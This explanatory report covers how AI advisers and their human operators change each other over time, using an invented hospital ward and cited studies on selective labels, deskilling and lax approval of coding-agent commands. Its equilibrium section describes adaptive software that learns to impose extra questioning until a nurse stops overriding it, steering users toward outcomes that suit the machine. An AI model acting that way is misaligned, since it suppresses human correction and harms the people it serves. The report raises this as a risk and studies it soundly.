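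False labels are hard to find afterwards. On a set of credit records, none of the three methods Adam and colleagues tried detected them better than chance. On the hospital data, the crude method of discarding every new case in which the model had predicted death worked best. These results are close to a worst case, since most of the simulations assumed that every false alarm came true.

#### Warnings that prevent harm

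Correct warnings can also introduce errors into a model. If a warning prompts a nurse to call a doctor in time, the record shows a patient who had alarming signs and did not deteriorate, and the next version may learn that the signs are harmless. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that replacing a risk score that already guides treatment leads to miscalibration, so the predicted risks no longer match the real ones.

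The effect can spread to other models. *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), explains that a model that helps prevent sepsis also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed. A new model for predicting death would then learn from outcomes that the sepsis model had changed, even if nobody had used a model to predict death before.

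Evidence from systems in use is scarce. In the conference poster *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since October 2020. They followed 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of them, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, so their trust was far from complete. In the simulated setting closest to CHARTwatch, an alert had a 10% chance of saving the patient from the outcome. Each retraining in that setting changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time. The researchers tested retraining only in simulation, so the real system may behave differently.

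Colacci and colleagues found that it may help to remove patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert might have saved them. But this removal inflates the recorded risk. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients with alerts would have deteriorated without them, and the alerts save 3. The full record shows 27 deteriorations among 100 patients, a little below the true risk of 30%. After the removal, it shows 27 among 27, or 100%. The model might still rank patients well, but an adviser that compares each patient's risk with a 10% threshold also needs accurate percentages.

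### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some outcomes never reach the record because of the decision itself. A court cannot learn whether a defendant would have failed to appear if the judge kept him in jail. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only for reports that staff choose to pursue. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the notation of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the record contains

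Y = Z · Y*,

where Y* is the outcome of interest and Z is 1 if the decision allows anyone to see it and 0 if not. On the ward, Y* is whether a patient would deteriorate without a call, and Z is 1 only if the nurse observes.

In the earlier group of 100 patients with identical records, 15 would deteriorate without help. Perceptive nurses escalated 20 patients, including 12 of those 15. Only 3 of the 80 patients they observed deteriorated, so an adviser trained on those 80 would estimate the risk at about 4% rather than 15%, because the nurses had already escalated most of the patients who needed help. It would then recommend observation for all 100.

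If nurses then deferred to the adviser in half of the cases they would have escalated, they would observe 90 patients, of whom 9 would deteriorate, and the estimate would rise to 10%. An adviser that learns from outcomes can therefore correct an error that learning from nurses' decisions would confirm, but here only after six more patients have deteriorated.

If the developers assume nothing about the 20 escalated patients, the number who would have deteriorated could be anywhere from 3 to 23. The 10% escalation threshold lies inside that range, so the developers cannot tell from the data what the adviser should recommend. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* obtains exact estimates by assuming that decision-makers know nothing relevant beyond the record, and that every kind of case has some chance of an observed outcome. Nurses who notice relevant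 signs missing from the record violate the first assumption, and according to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), judges probably do too.

Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a 2017 study of bail that used the roughly random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. If the hospital assigned patients to nurses at random, the outcomes of patients whom relaxed nurses observed would show what might have happened to those whom cautious nurses escalated if they had only been observed.

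Developers can also use agreement between experts. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when experts know nothing beyond the record, and proposes using experts' consistent decisions to fill in missing outcomes. If nearly every nurse escalates a certain kind of patient, the developers would label those patients as needing escalation. This fails if the nurses share a bias. It also fails if they agree because they all read the same advice, so the developers should count only unassisted decisions.

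### Comparing the remedies

Developers can limit these feedback loops in several ways, and the EU's AI Act requires makers of some high-risk systems to address them. Suppose the ward makes 100 decisions a day, five of them about patients on strong painkillers. The developers do not know which patients the adviser misjudges, so they sample a tenth of all decisions for 100 days. The sample contains 1,000 decisions, and about 50 of them concern patients on strong painkillers.

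| Remedy | Cost over 100 days | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold advice in the sample | 1,000 decisions without advice | Some patients lose the benefit of good advice |
| Record a decision before showing advice | 5.6 hours of nurses' time, at 20 seconds each | Nurses may answer carelessly or recall past advice |
| Weight assisted decisions | Little extra work | The developers must know how often nurses give way |
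| Review cases independently | 167 hours of senior nurses' time, at 10 minutes each | Reviewers may share the ward's mistakes |

#### Withholding advice

Randomly withholding advice gives the cleanest comparison, because the two groups of patients differ only by chance, but it is also the hardest method to justify. In the earlier group with a 15% risk, nurses without advice missed about 3 more deteriorations per 100 patients. For the patients on painkillers, withholding the wrong advice would prevent 8 missed deteriorations per 100. The hospital cannot know which patients would benefit until it has run the test.

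Adam and colleagues argued in 2020 that clinics would not accept randomised predictions, because two similar patients might receive different predictions. The objection is weaker when the adviser is new and unproven, because patients in the sample get the care they would have had without the adviser.

If the hospital always showed warnings and withheld only recommendations to observe, nurses would soon learn that a blank screen means a low estimated risk, so their decisions would no longer be unassisted.

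#### Deciding first

If the nurse enters her decision before she sees the advice, she still gets advice for every patient, and the log shows how often she changes her decision to match it. In the Cognitive Shadow experiment on judging aircraft, people who decided first were also more accurate. Adam and colleagues (2022) suggest recording clinicians' opinions just before and just after a prediction, but only for a random fraction of patients, to avoid disrupting their work. In an emergency, the software should show its advice without asking for a decision first.

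Noti and Chen found that constant advice changes first decisions too, so these eventually stop being independent. Hospitals often have an earlier baseline from a silent trial, in which the model runs on live cases but nobody sees its output. A silent trial cannot reveal the feedback loop, but the developers should keep its records separate because every decision in them is unassisted.

#### Weighting assisted decisions

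If nurses give way in a share s of the cases they would have escalated, the developers can estimate the unassisted rate as

assisted rate / (1 − s).

With s = 50%, the 40% escalation rate on the ward becomes 80%, and the adviser learns to recommend escalation. Any estimate of s above 20% would correct this error, but an estimate of 10% gives only 44%, so the error remains. Too high an estimate creates new errors. If unassisted nurses escalate 30% of another group, and give way half the time, the assisted rate is 15%. With an estimate of s = 75%, this becomes 60%, and the adviser would wrongly recommend escalation. Weighting lets the developers use a smaller unassisted sample, but they still need some first decisions to estimate s.

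*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) takes a related approach, in which the model predicts what would happen if nobody used the system. Under the paper's assumptions, retraining does not change such a model, but this approach also needs some data from before the system was used or from cases where it wasn't used.

#### Checking outcomes independently

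Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts confirm diagnoses, or following up the patients. The experts should see the full record and what happened later, but not the adviser's recommendation, which could sway them as it swayed the nurses.

Counting outcomes can also expose the error. If the adviser put the risk of deterioration for patients on painkillers at 5%, that would imply 2 or 3 deteriorations among 50 such patients whom the nurses observed. About 10 would actually deteriorate, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This check does not depend on anyone's judgment, but it works only after patients have come to harm.

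First decisions can help developers choose which cases to review. If nurses who hadn't yet seen the advice wanted to escalate 40 of the 50 patients on painkillers, the developers would know that the nurses and the adviser disagree, but not who is right. Senior nurses could then review those 50 cases instead of the whole sample.

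## How operators change as they use an adviser

Working with an adviser for months will change nurses, even if the developers never update it, which makes the nurses' unassisted decisions less useful as a check on the adviser. A nurse on the invented ward will form beliefs about when the adviser fails and decide how far to rely on it. She may also gain or lose skill, and she may stop checking the advice. Each change affects what developers can conclude from whether she later accepts or overrides the adviser's advice.

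### Learning when the adviser fails

The most useful part of a nurse's mental model of the adviser, meaning her picture of how it works, is knowing for which patients it tends to give wrong advice. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients are on strong painkillers, and the adviser is right for 50% of them and 95% of the others. A new nurse overrides 5 recommendations in every 100, more or less at random, so only about one override in ten corrects a mistake. A year later, she has noticed the pattern and looks closely at the 10 patients on painkillers. She still overrides 5 recommendations, but now 4 of those overrides correct a mistake.

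Her acceptance rate is 95% in both years, but the share of her overrides that correct a mistake has risen from about 10% to 80%. Developers who pool the two years would give her early guesses as much weight as her later, better-informed overrides. Her acceptances may have changed too. If she no longer looks closely at the other 90 patients, her acceptance of the advice for them is little evidence that it was right.

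A trainer could measure a nurse's mental model of the adviser by showing her simulated patients and asking, before each recommendation, whether the adviser will get it right. The trainer would then compare her answers with the adviser's results for each kind of patient, because she can know that the adviser is right about 90% of the time without knowing which kinds of patients it gets wrong. Her mental model can also become outdated when the developers update the adviser.

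#### Misunderstanding what a prediction means

An operator may also be mistaken about the data behind a prediction. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a doctor who uses a model's prediction as evidence of how well a treatment works. The model learned from past patients, but its prediction does not account for the dose they received, so the doctor has to rely on her own belief about the dose.

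In a simplified version of the simulation, past patients similar to the doctor's current one received 12 units of chemotherapy and lived 16 months. The doctor knows they would have lived 4 months without treatment. Each unit added one month. She chooses between 10 and 20 units, and gives 20 only if she expects the extra 10 to add more than 5 months.

| The doctor's mistake | Without the adviser | After a prediction of 16 months |
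|---|---|---|
| She thinks each unit adds only 0.3 months | She gives 10 units, and the patient lives 14 months | She works out that 12 units added 12 months, gives 20, and the patient lives 24 months |
| She thinks past patients received 30 units | She gives 20 units, and the patient lives 24 months | She concludes that 30 units added 12 months, or 0.4 each, gives 10, and the patient lives 14 months |

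The same correct prediction fixes one mistake but turns the other into a worse decision than she would have made alone. She reasons perfectly in both cases, so she doesn't need to think harder but to know how doctors treated the patients in the training data. In this example, however, her belief about the dose does harm only if it is more than twice the true figure.

Nyberg and colleagues suggest asking future users about such beliefs before release, simulating the decisions that would follow, and correcting harmful beliefs in training. Their simulation covers a single interaction with an ideally rational doctor, so it does not show how often real doctors make this mistake or whether experience would correct it.

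A low risk estimate on the ward is similarly ambiguous. It may be low because similar patients do well without help, or because nurses usually called for help in time. A nurse who wrongly assumes the first reason will choose to observe the patient instead of calling for help, and the log will record that she accepted the advice.

### Relying too much or too little

To measure the nurse's reliance on the adviser, developers need to know what she decided before she saw its advice. Suppose she and the adviser initially disagree about 40 patients, and the adviser is right about 25 of them and wrong about 15. If she switches to its advice in 15 of the 25 cases where it is right and 6 of the 15 where it is wrong, she follows good advice 60% of the time and bad advice 40% of the time. The first figure should be high and the second low. A high second figure may be a sign of automation bias, the tendency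 to go along with an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other information.

Asking nurses how much they trust the adviser may be a poor substitute for measuring how they use it, though asking is easier. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026), who studied 17 military aviators in a simulated flying task, note that it is still unclear how well reported trust matches actual use of automation.

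People often rely on good advice too little. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people performed a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. The more useful the aid was, the further they fell short of the best results they could have achieved. If operators accept advice at the same rate after an adviser improves, they may therefore not be taking full advantage of the improvement.

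Practice may help. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, had people judge the movements of ships with help from a machine-learning aid. At first, participants had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Once they could choose, they collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they still performed better than in trials without it.

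The training therefore did not fully establish the habits it was meant to teach. A comparison with unaided trials also cannot separate the benefit of the training from the benefit of having the aid. The result shows why developers should record how much evidence an operator looked at. Operators may look at less evidence soon after their training ends, and a decision made after a quick look is weaker training data for the adviser than the same decision made after a thorough one.

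A nurse who relies too much on the adviser accepts its errors, which are then recorded as the nurse's own decisions. Relying on it too little leads the nurse to override good advice, and developers may mistake those overrides for corrections.

### Losing skill

To find out whether operators are losing skill, researchers have to test them without the adviser, before and after a period of use. The best-known clinical evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting adenomas. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others.

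The researchers compared examinations done without AI from about three months before its introduction with those from about three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, and it had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software. There are several other possible explanations for the fall:

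- The number of examinations at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. Doctors may have been more hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.
- The patients were different. Those in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, although more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything.
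- Much of the fall came from five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be chance. Unusually high rates also tend to fall back towards the average without any loss of skill.

The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the study does not show that doctors began to miss the most dangerous growths. Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people used to AI support may be less motivated and focused without it, and they call for randomised crossover trials.

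The study also shows a problem with testing an adviser by withholding it from some patients. If using the adviser makes doctors worse at working without it, comparing assisted and unassisted cases will exaggerate its benefit. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it, but both rates were below the original 28.4%.

Developers can't always rely on unassisted decisions to correct an adviser, because its advice may have changed how operators decide without it. Before release, nurses on the ward escalated 80% of patients on strong painkillers. If a year of wrong advice to observe these patients lowered the rate to 45%, even when nurses decided without seeing the advice, a new sample of unassisted decisions would support the adviser's mistake. The hospital should therefore keep its records from before release and occasionally test nurses on simulated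 patients for whom the right decision is known.

#### Failing to acquire skill

People who rely on an adviser while they are still learning a skill may never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups and had them complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. One group could use an AI assistant but was not significantly faster. Both groups then took a quiz without AI, on which the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that people need most when they supervise an AI.

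Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and identified six patterns of use. Average scores were between 65% and 86% in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and between 24% and 39% in the other three, where they relied on the AI to write or repair their code. However, the six patterns covered only about 26 people, who chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with.

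In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with code that people had just produced. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses. In half of the conditions, students used a coding agent that edited their files. In the other half, they used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Students with the agent worked faster and more accurately but understood their own code much less well. Those who accepted its edits automatically tended to understand least. Students reported understanding less with the agent but still preferred it, so training it on their preferences would not correct the problem.

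The experiment also shows why assisted work is a poor guide to an operator's ability. Students who had scored higher on a background quiz did better on the first task if they had the chatbot, but not if they had the agent, which brought nearly everyone to a high score. Yao makes the same point about 10,419 competitive programmers (*When the Scaffold Stays On*, 2026). A programmer who uses AI instead of practising can submit work as good as that of one who uses it to practise better, and Yao argues that supervised contests without AI can distinguish the two. Developers who want to give more weight to the best nurses' decisions therefore need to measure nurses' skill when they work without the adviser.

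### When advice teaches

Other studies found no loss, or a gain. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who trained with a code generator wrote code that was 1.8 times as correct during training as the code of a group without one. When they later worked without the generator, they did about as well as the other group. A week later they did slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance. These learners had to modify code by hand between the assisted tasks.

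*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews trials with sharply different results. In one, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those with a plain GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher on practice problems than those without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. In another, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them. Their skills improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large gain.

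These results suggest that people learn from advice when they still do the work themselves and the AI responds to it, and that advice hinders learning when the AI supplies the answer. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a consistent result from an experiment with logic puzzles. People took a test without AI, worked with optional AI help, and then took another test without it. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse on the second test. The first test matters because people who already found the puzzles hard may have asked for help more often.

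The explanation is still uncertain because, according to the review, the trials randomly assigned the kind of AI people used, not how much they thought, and measured their thinking only partly or not at all. A hospital could test the explanation by having some nurses decide before seeing the advice and others after, then comparing their skill on simulated patients.

#### Today's best advice may teach less

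A person also needs the chance to learn from the information she finds difficult. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analysed an adviser that chooses which test results a doctor sees, after which she makes the prediction herself. Let a_i be the true weight of test i and h_i the weight she gives it. If the tests are independent, have been put on a common scale, and she is right about the average patient, her mean squared error is

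Σ_hidden a_i² + Σ_shown (a_i − h_i)².

Hiding a test loses the information in it, and showing it adds an error if she misreads it. Their example has three tests:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if hidden | Error if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, the adviser should show tests 2 and 3, which gives an error of 0.0925. Showing all three raises the error to 0.2525, because the doctor greatly overrates test 1, even though it is the most informative test.

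Now suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. Showing everything leads to a loss of 0.2525 for the first patient and none afterwards. Hiding test 1 leads to a loss of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because she never learns the test's weight. Over three patients, the total loss is 0.2525 if everything is shown and 0.2725 if test 1 is hidden, so showing everything is better. If each patient counts δ times as much as the one before, showing everything is better in the long run when δ is above 0.64.

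Noti and colleagues prove that the adviser can do as well as possible by showing the same set of tests every time. That set is more informative when the adviser gives more weight to later decisions or the doctor learns faster. Buçinca and colleagues tested a learning policy with a similar aim and got mixed results.

The proofs cover slow learners, but they assume that the doctor's weights get closer to the truth each time she sees a test, so they don't cover people who learn the wrong lesson or nothing, perhaps because they rarely see outcomes. The main analysis also assumes that the adviser knows both the true weights and the doctor's. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) extends the model to tests whose results tend to rise and fall together, as patients' signs often do.

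An adviser that hides test 1 would collect fairly accurate decisions from the doctor, but none that revealed her mistake about that test. The mistake would appear only when she had to work without the adviser.

### Checking less

An operator can keep all her skill but stop using it to check the advice. Some of the largest datasets on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asked users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

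The 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only 1% were dangerous. Anthropic therefore gave 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each, as a test, among their ordinary requests. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

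Anthropic published these results to promote a feature that replaces most human approvals. The testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which may explain part of the decline. The results are still a strong reason to be wary of using approvals as training data. If people approve 98% of safe commands and 95% of dangerous ones, an approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe.

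Operators can also change how they check an adviser's work. The Decoder, reporting on another Anthropic analysis from 2026, says that new users give Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving every step and started watching for signs of trouble instead.

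It is hard to be sure, because people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who give up earlier. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), which republishes the text of the analysis, adds that some users may just be changing a default setting they never liked. Developers should not count an action that ran automatically as one the user accepted. An interruption is better evidence, since the user had to notice something and act.

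### What a rise in acceptance means

Suppose that the adviser on the ward is right about 80 of every 100 patients, and that nurses accept 80% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. They accept 64 + 8 = 72 recommendations. Some months later, the acceptance rate is 78%. At least three quite different changes could have produced exactly this figure:

| | Advice that is right | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Acceptance rate | Share of accepted advice that is wrong | Share of overridden advice that is wrong |
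|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 80% | 40% | 72% | 11% | 43% |
| Better advice | 95% | 80% | 40% | 78% | 3% | 14% |
| Better judgement of the adviser | 80% | 95% | 10% | 78% | 3% | 82% |
| Less checking | 80% | 85% | 50% | 78% | 13% | 45% |

Even a fixed adviser can give better advice if the ward starts to receive patients whom the adviser assesses accurately. Nurses' overrides then become less useful for training, because most of them reject good advice. If nurses have become better at judging the adviser's recommendations, their overrides become much more useful. If nurses are checking less, 10 of the 78 recommendations they accept are wrong, compared with 2 in each of the other two cases.

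The last two columns show how a review of past cases could distinguish between the explanations. Senior nurses would judge a random sample of accepted and overridden recommendations against the full record and the outcome, without knowing which ones the nurse had accepted. Among 50 overrides, they would probably find about 7 wrong recommendations if the advice had improved, 41 if the nurses' judgement had improved, and 22 or 23 if the nurses were checking less.

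Acceptance may also rise because nurses already agree with the adviser before they see its recommendation, which their first decisions can reveal. They may have learned something true from the adviser or picked up its mistakes, and only outcomes or cases with known answers can show which.

The most direct way to test whether nurses are checking recommendations is to include some deliberately wrong ones in a simulator exercise. Out of 20 wrong recommendations, nurses would accept about 2 if their judgement had improved as in the table, and about 10 if they were checking less. They would probably be more alert in an exercise than on a night shift, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one. The time they take on live cases is harder to interpret, because a nurse who knows what to look for can be as quick as one who does not check.

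## What happens when operator and adviser adapt at the same time

If a hospital updates its adviser while the nurses are still learning to use it, each side changes what the other has to learn. Even if both are correcting real mistakes, together they can overcorrect or settle on a shared mistake.

### Two corrections for one error

Suppose the adviser's risk figures on the invented ward run 10 percentage points too high, so a patient with a 15% risk appears as 25%. The nurse learns to subtract something in her head, while the developers lower the figures. Each month, both respond to the error e that remains in the risk she acts on. If she removes a share b of it and the developers remove a share a, then

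e_{t+1} = (1 − a − b) · e_t.

| Share that each removes | Error, month by month |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10, 2, 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 10, −6, 3.6 |
| 1.2 | 10, −14, 19.6 |

A negative error means that the nurse now underestimates the risk. If she and the developers each correct 0.8 of the same 10-point error at the same time, they remove 16 points in total and leave an error of −6. The error still shrinks with each step because a + b is below 2. At 1.2 each, it grows, although it would shrink if only one of them made corrections (10, −2, 0.4). It would also shrink if they took turns, because a correction by one and then the other multiplies the error by (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 0.04 when a and b are both 1.2.

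Once the error in the nurse's estimates is gone, the adviser has made a/(a + b) of the correction. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the developers have lowered the figures by 7.5 points and the nurse subtracts the other 2.5. The faster the adviser adapts, the less the operator has to learn. But the figures on the screen are still 2.5 points too high, and a new nurse who trusts them will overestimate every risk. If the developers then check the figures against outcomes and remove the last 2.5 points, the experienced nurse will underestimate risks until she learns to stop subtracting.

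### Agreeing on the wrong threshold

The nurse and the adviser can also come to agree without either being right. Suppose the nurse escalates patients above a 20% risk, while the adviser recommends escalation above 10%. In each round, the developers train the adviser on her decisions, which moves its threshold toward hers by 0.3 of the gap. She gets used to its advice and moves her threshold toward the adviser's by 0.1 of the gap.

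| Round | Nurse's threshold | Adviser's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 19% | 13% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 14.8% |
| Eventually | 17.5% | 17.5% |

If n and m are the starting thresholds of nurse and adviser, they meet at

(a·n + b·m) / (a + b).

This formula doesn't include the right threshold, which is 10% at the ward's costs. The adviser started there and moved away from it. The ward now observes patients with a 15% risk, at an average cost of 1.5 units each instead of 1, while the acceptance rate has risen steadily. If the adviser had adapted at the nurse's speed and the nurse at the adviser's, they would have met at 12.5%. The two settle closer to the starting threshold of whichever moves less, so an adviser fixed at 10% would eventually bring the nurse to 10%, which would be an improvement only because the hospital had set that threshold correctly.

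### Equilibria

In both examples, each side reacts to the other by a fixed formula. Game theory instead models them as players who each try to get the best result for themselves. An equilibrium is a point where neither has a reason to change, and which equilibrium a pair reaches can depend on how the machine adapts.

Suppose a nurse makes h overrides in a shift and the software asks her m questions about them. She thinks two overrides would be right, and each question adds one unit to her loss, so her loss is ½(h − 2)² + m. The developers have given the software a loss of ½(m − h)² + ½h², which is low when the number of questions is close to the number of overrides and there are few overrides.

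| Questions the software asks | Her best number of overrides | Her cost | Software's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two a shift, whatever she does | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One per override | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Two per override | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When the number of questions doesn't depend on her overrides, the nurse makes the two she thinks are right, and the software can't do better by asking more or fewer questions. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing alone. When each override brings one question, she can anticipate the software's response when choosing her overrides. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the nurse as leader and the software as follower.

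When the software asks two questions per override, its response gives the operator an incentive not to override. A single override would now lose her 2.5 units, so she makes none, although she still believes two recommendations are wrong. When one player chooses a response rule to steer the other, the result is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) tested whether people end up at such points. The machine had the same cost function as the software above. In each of three experiments, 20 people moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as small as possible. The bar showed the person's cost, which depended on both their movement and an action of the machine that they could not see.

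In one experiment, the machine adjusted its action during each trial by gradient descent, taking small steps in whatever direction lowered its penalty score. At the slowest of the seven speeds tested, people ended up near the Nash equilibrium, and at the fastest near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader, which lowered people's penalty scores. If people had also been using gradient descent, the machine's speed would not have changed where the two ended up. People seem instead to have found their best choice given how the machine responded.

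In another experiment, the machine repeatedly estimated how the person responded to it and chose its best rule given that estimate. Its rules moved towards the point where each side's expectations about the other are correct. This favoured the human, although the change in people's actions was too small to be statistically significant.

The remaining experiment used a simpler method and had a worse result for people. The machine tried two slightly different rules, compared how well each served its own objective, and moved towards the better one, without estimating what the person wanted. Over repeated rounds, this brought people's actions to the point that was best for the machine and worse for them. People chose sensibly given the rule they faced, but this did not protect them because the machine set the rule.

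Software on the ward could arrive at the two-question rule in the same way. If it starts by asking one question per override, each small increase in questioning lowers the quantity it is trained to minimize, until the nurse stops overriding. This could happen without anyone intending it, so the hospital should decide how much effort an override takes and not let training change it.

### How fast a decoder should learn

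A machine that adapted quickly helped people in the experiment with gradient descent but made them perform worse with a muscle-controlled interface. Madduri (2024) reports the interface experiment in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Amy Orsborn and Samuel Burden. Fourteen people followed a moving target with a cursor by tensing their forearm muscles. A grid of 64 electrodes picked up the muscle signals, and a program called a decoder turned them into cursor movement. The work has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and Meta's research arm was one of its funders, according to the university news article *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026).

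The decoder began each five-minute trial with random settings and updated them about every 20 seconds by

D_new = α · D_old + (1 − α) · D*,

where D is the table of weights that converts muscle signals into movement, and D* is the table that would have worked best over the previous 20 seconds, allowing for a penalty on large weights. Madduri calls α the learning rate, but a higher α means slower learning, because it keeps more of the old decoder. The slow setting was 0.75 and the fast one 0.25.

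People's tracking improved more during a trial with the slow decoder than with the fast one (p = 0.0001). By Madduri's estimate, the way they controlled the cursor also changed less with the fast decoder. Madduri suggests that this decoder may have changed too quickly for people to keep up. It could also have left them less to learn, as in the example of the risk figures, but then they should not have tracked the target worse.

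This is compatible with Chasnov and colleagues' finding if people mainly need a machine they can predict. The fast machine in Chasnov's study always responded to the person's action in the same way, so greater speed made its response easier to anticipate. But the fast decoder refitted itself to 20 seconds of noisy signals, so the same muscle contraction could move the cursor differently after every update. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

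Madduri also varied the penalty on large weights. With a heavier penalty, the decoder amplified the muscle signals less and people worked harder on average, though some kept their effort the same and accepted a slower cursor. Tracking, the main measure of performance, did not clearly change, so it would not have revealed the extra effort. Similarly, an adviser that gave shorter explanations might leave nurses with more to look up while their decisions stayed just as accurate, so a hospital should also record how long nurses take.

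#### Whether the users really changed

Waggoner argues in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2026) that the data reflect the person and decoder together, so they cannot be used to isolate how the person adapted. The researchers estimated each person's strategy by fitting a regression to short stretches of the trial. But a new decoder also changes where the cursor goes, which changes the situations the person has to respond to.

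The same problem can arise on a ward. Suppose a nurse always escalates 70% of confused patients and 10% of the others. If 20% of her patients are confused, she escalates 22% overall. If the updated software sends half of the confused patients to another unit and patients who aren't confused take their beds, her overall rate falls to 16%. Developers who looked only at the overall rate would think the update had changed her judgement.

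Waggoner proves that different sequences of strategies can produce identical estimates. The proof relies on changes that cancel out within a stretch of data, or on data too limited to distinguish the strategies, so it shows that the estimates could be misleading, not that they were. The finding that people tracked better with the slow decoder does not depend on these estimates. Waggoner suggests isolating the person's learning by adding small random changes to the decoder, or by running longer experiments without frequent resets.

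#### Whether to adapt at all

Other research on interfaces also favours restraint in how they adapt. According to the review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, retraining a decoder completely every day disrupts users' learning, while occasional adjustments let them develop much the same skill as they would with a fixed decoder. In simulations, De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, found that a fairly broad range of adaptation speeds worked for any given user. Similarly, in Madduri's pilot tests, only the fastest of three settings harmed control.

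*Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) shows that, under the assumptions of its mathematical framework, co-adaptation can never beat the best fixed decoder used by someone who learns it as well as possible. Adaptation may still be useful, because designers rarely know the best decoder in advance and signals drift, but an adaptive system needs a justification, such as changing conditions or a poor first version.

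People can also benefit from adjusting to a machine that is learning from them. *X2T* (2022) describes a typing interface that learns from its users' feedback. The researchers trained and tested it on inputs from people using the ordinary interface, and on inputs from people using the adaptive one. It did better on the second set because people had changed their input to suit the adaptive interface.

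### From cursors to advice

A nurse's situation differs from cursor control in three ways that affect how far these results apply to her. She may wait days for an outcome instead of seeing every error at once. She can ignore her adviser, while a person steering a cursor can move it only through the decoder. Nurses and managers may also disagree about the right threshold, but no one disputes where the cursor should be.

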